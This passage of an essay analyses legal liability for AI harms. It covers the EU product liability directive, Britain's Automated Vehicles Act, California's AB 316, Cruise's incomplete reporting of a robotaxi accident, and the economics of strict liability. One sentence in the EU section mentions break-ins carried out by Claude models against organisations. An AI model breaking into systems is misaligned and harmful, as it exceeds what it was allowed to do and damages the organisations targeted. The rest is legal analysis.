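Ana's case is fairly easy because the dose was plainly wrong. A woman whose cancer an AI system missed would have a harder time proving a defect. The software might find more cancers than most radiologists and still miss one in five, so missing hers doesn't prove it was defective. The court would have to decide whether to compare it with an average radiologist, a careful one or rival software. Courts make similar comparisons in negligence cases, and strict liability was supposed to avoid them. If she sued the radiologist instead, she would probably have to prove negligence, because the directive does not cover services.

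The break-ins by Claude models also fall largely outside the directive, because most of the victims were organisations. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault by an AI system's developer or user, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents involving AI agents have renewed calls for liability rules, including rules for harm during testing.

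The European Parliament debated AI liability in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable like the makers of other products. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already provides a full set of rules. This doesn't fully address their demand, because the Act regulates companies but doesn't give injured people a right to compensation.

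Part of that rulebook is also not yet in force. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them, stay alert to automation bias and stop them. Lawmakers postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay also affects compensation, because breaking a mandatory safety rule creates a presumption that the product is defective. Ana's pump failed in February 2028, six months before the duties would apply to it, so she could not rely on a breach of them.

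Each EU country has to write the liability directive into its own law, and until it does, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive against a company. By August 2026, only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had passed their laws, while eight other countries had published bills, according to an article that Covington (2025) has kept updating. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*, a business group has asked the Commission to clarify the directive's presumptions, and business leaders have warned that uneven national laws could lead to more litigation.

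### A company that answers for the driving

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must authorise a vehicle before it may drive itself, and a company takes responsibility for how it drives. A robotaxi with nobody in charge inside it also needs a licensed operator.

The government's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British courts already judge human drivers by much the same standard, which is higher than that of the average driver and resembles the one Koopman recommends. But the wording doesn't specify whether a vehicle has to meet the standard in every situation or only overall. Waymo's cars in autumn 2025, for example, might have met it on crashes per mile but not on their behaviour around school buses. The Act separately requires an acceptably low risk of traffic offences, so a fleet that kept passing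 stopped school buses could fail that requirement even if it never hit anyone.

Some self-driving cars will carry a "user-in-charge", a person who could take over but isn't driving. The Act protects this person from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The protection ends once the car has signalled them to take over and they have had enough time to respond. From then on, they must drive as carefully as anyone else.

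The Act also treats a car as travelling autonomously only if nobody is watching it or the road in order to intervene immediately. Uber's arrangement in Tempe would not have qualified, because it depended on Vasquez to do that. The immunity would therefore not have protected her, but a company could not get authorisation as self-driving for a car that still needs someone like her to catch its errors. That restriction does more to prevent a moral crumple zone than asking jurors to be fairer to drivers.

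Compensation comes from an older law, a 2018 Act under which the insurer of an automated car pays for injuries the car causes while driving itself, then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective, so someone hit by a self-driving car in Britain would have an easier claim than Ana. For other AI products, Britain still relies on a 1987 law based on the old EU directive, and it is unclear how that law applies to standalone software. Northern Ireland is an exception because it has to implement the new directive by the same deadline as EU countries, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. A patient in Belfast could therefore have a stronger claim than one in Glasgow.

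Regulators can fine a company, order it to make changes, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to reduce future risks, without assigning blame, much like the NTSB. Engineers may talk to them more openly than to a prosecutor.

Most of this has yet to take effect. When the Act became law in May 2024, the Department for Transport said that self-driving vehicles could be on British roads by 2026. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

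### What Cruise left out

Inspectors and regulators depend on companies for most of their evidence. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on safety* highlights the Act's duty to disclose safety data, which is backed by criminal penalties. An accident in San Francisco shows why such a duty matters.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, which is sensible after a minor collision. It dragged the woman, who was still underneath, about 20 feet.

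Cruise's employees met regulators the next day. A law firm Cruise later hired to investigate found that the employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California's motor vehicle department learned of it from another agency and suspended the company's permits on 24 October. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaves after a collision.

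With the dragging left out, the accident looked like terrible luck that might have happened to any driver, caused mainly by the person who had hit the woman first. The dragging revealed a fault shared by Cruise cars with that software, because any of them might have tried to pull over in the same situation. Regulators who didn't know about the dragging would have had little reason to demand a fix.

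Cruise reportedly paid the woman at least $8 million, so compensation worked reasonably well even though the company had failed to explain properly what happened. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, admitted filing a false report and accepted a criminal fine of $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Under the British Act, withholding relevant safety information is an offence, and a more serious one if the danger later kills or badly injures someone. Cruise withheld information after the woman was injured, so the more serious offence would have applied only if a car had dragged another person before Cruise fixed the problem. That distinction seems right, since the strongest reason to punish a company for withholding information is the further harm this allows.

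### How the two laws divide accountability

| | EU directive | British Act |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the error | Companies disclose evidence if a court orders it in a lawsuit | Companies must give regulators safety information, and inspectors investigate |
| Compensating the victim | The manufacturer pays without proof of negligence | Covered by the 2018 Act, under which the insurer pays first |
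| Sanctions | None | Fines, loss of authorisation, and prosecution for withholding information |
| Correcting the fault | Indirect, through the cost of future claims | Regulators can order changes or take vehicles off the road |

The British system is more complete, but it covers only automated vehicles, while the directive covers products as varied as insulin pumps, chatbots and cars. The directive provides only compensation. If the companies settled with Ana before the court ordered any disclosure, she might never learn why the pump failed, and nothing in the directive would make them fix it. Other EU laws let regulators require companies to fix medical devices, so this gap matters less in Ana's case than it would for software that no safety regulator oversees.

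### California's ban on one excuse

Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused. In 2024 the airline denied responsibility, calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). A tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible. Schneier argues that if companies could escape liability by blaming an AI system, they would have a reason to replace doctors and lawyers with AI even when it made more mistakes.

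Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Matthias thought a similar argument would be true of learning machines, but the law bars it whether or not he was right.

AB 316 is narrower than it might appear. It does not introduce strict liability, so the injured person still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for a claim. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, other people's share of the fault and whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. In a negligence case, a company can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do, which may protect it in many of the same cases as the banned argument that the model did it by itself. The ban is still worth having because it stops a company from treating its own software as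 an independent third party.

### For and against strict liability

The economic argument for strict liability starts from a weakness of negligence. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a company could spend €1 million on extra tests that would prevent ten injuries costing €150,000 each. The expected loss is €1.5 million, so skipping the tests would be negligent. But the company holds the evidence, and perhaps only a third of victims could prove negligence. The company would then expect to pay €500,000 in claims if it skipped the tests, which is less than the €1 million they cost. If every victim could claim without proving negligence, it would expect to pay €1.5 million and would save money by running the tests.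 Strict liability has this effect only if victims can prove the defect, which is why the directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions are important.

The main argument against strict liability is that it could hold back AI that is safer than people. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people over some distance and negligence law makes them pay for 60 of those injuries. A robotaxi fleet that injured 68% fewer people, the same as the reduction in crashes that the IIHS found for Waymo, would injure 32. Its owner would pay for fewer injuries than the human drivers, even if it had to pay for all 32. The owner of a fleet that was only 20% safer would have to pay for all 80 people it injured, which is more than the human drivers pay for, even though the fleet hurt fewer people. On these invented figures, strict liability penalises any system less than 40% safer than people.

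This is more a reason to apply similar rules to people and machines than a reason to go easier on machines. In France and Germany, most pedestrians injured by cars already receive compensation without having to prove that the driver was negligent, so a robotaxi company there would have much less of a disadvantage. The objection is stronger in medicine, where patients usually have to prove that a doctor was negligent. The cost of the supplier's strict liability might raise the price of a prescribing system so much that a hospital rejected it, even though it was slightly safer than the hospital's doctors.

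Strict liability also needs somebody who can pay. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers to sort AI systems by risk and ownership, as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves. An AI system that drives a car is like a dangerous dog, whose owner can be liable. Dangerous AI agents that nobody controls would be like wolves, and there may be no owner to sue. The EU directive has a milder version of this problem because it exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the defects.

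Some harm will remain even when strict liability works as intended. If the extra tests cost €2 million instead of €1 million, the company would save money by skipping them and paying the ten victims. That may be acceptable when the injuries are minor, but few people would accept it for deaths, so regulators still need the power to require precautions that a company would rather not pay for. And because a claimant doesn't have to prove negligence, a trial may never establish who decided to skip the tests, which is what some families sue to find out.
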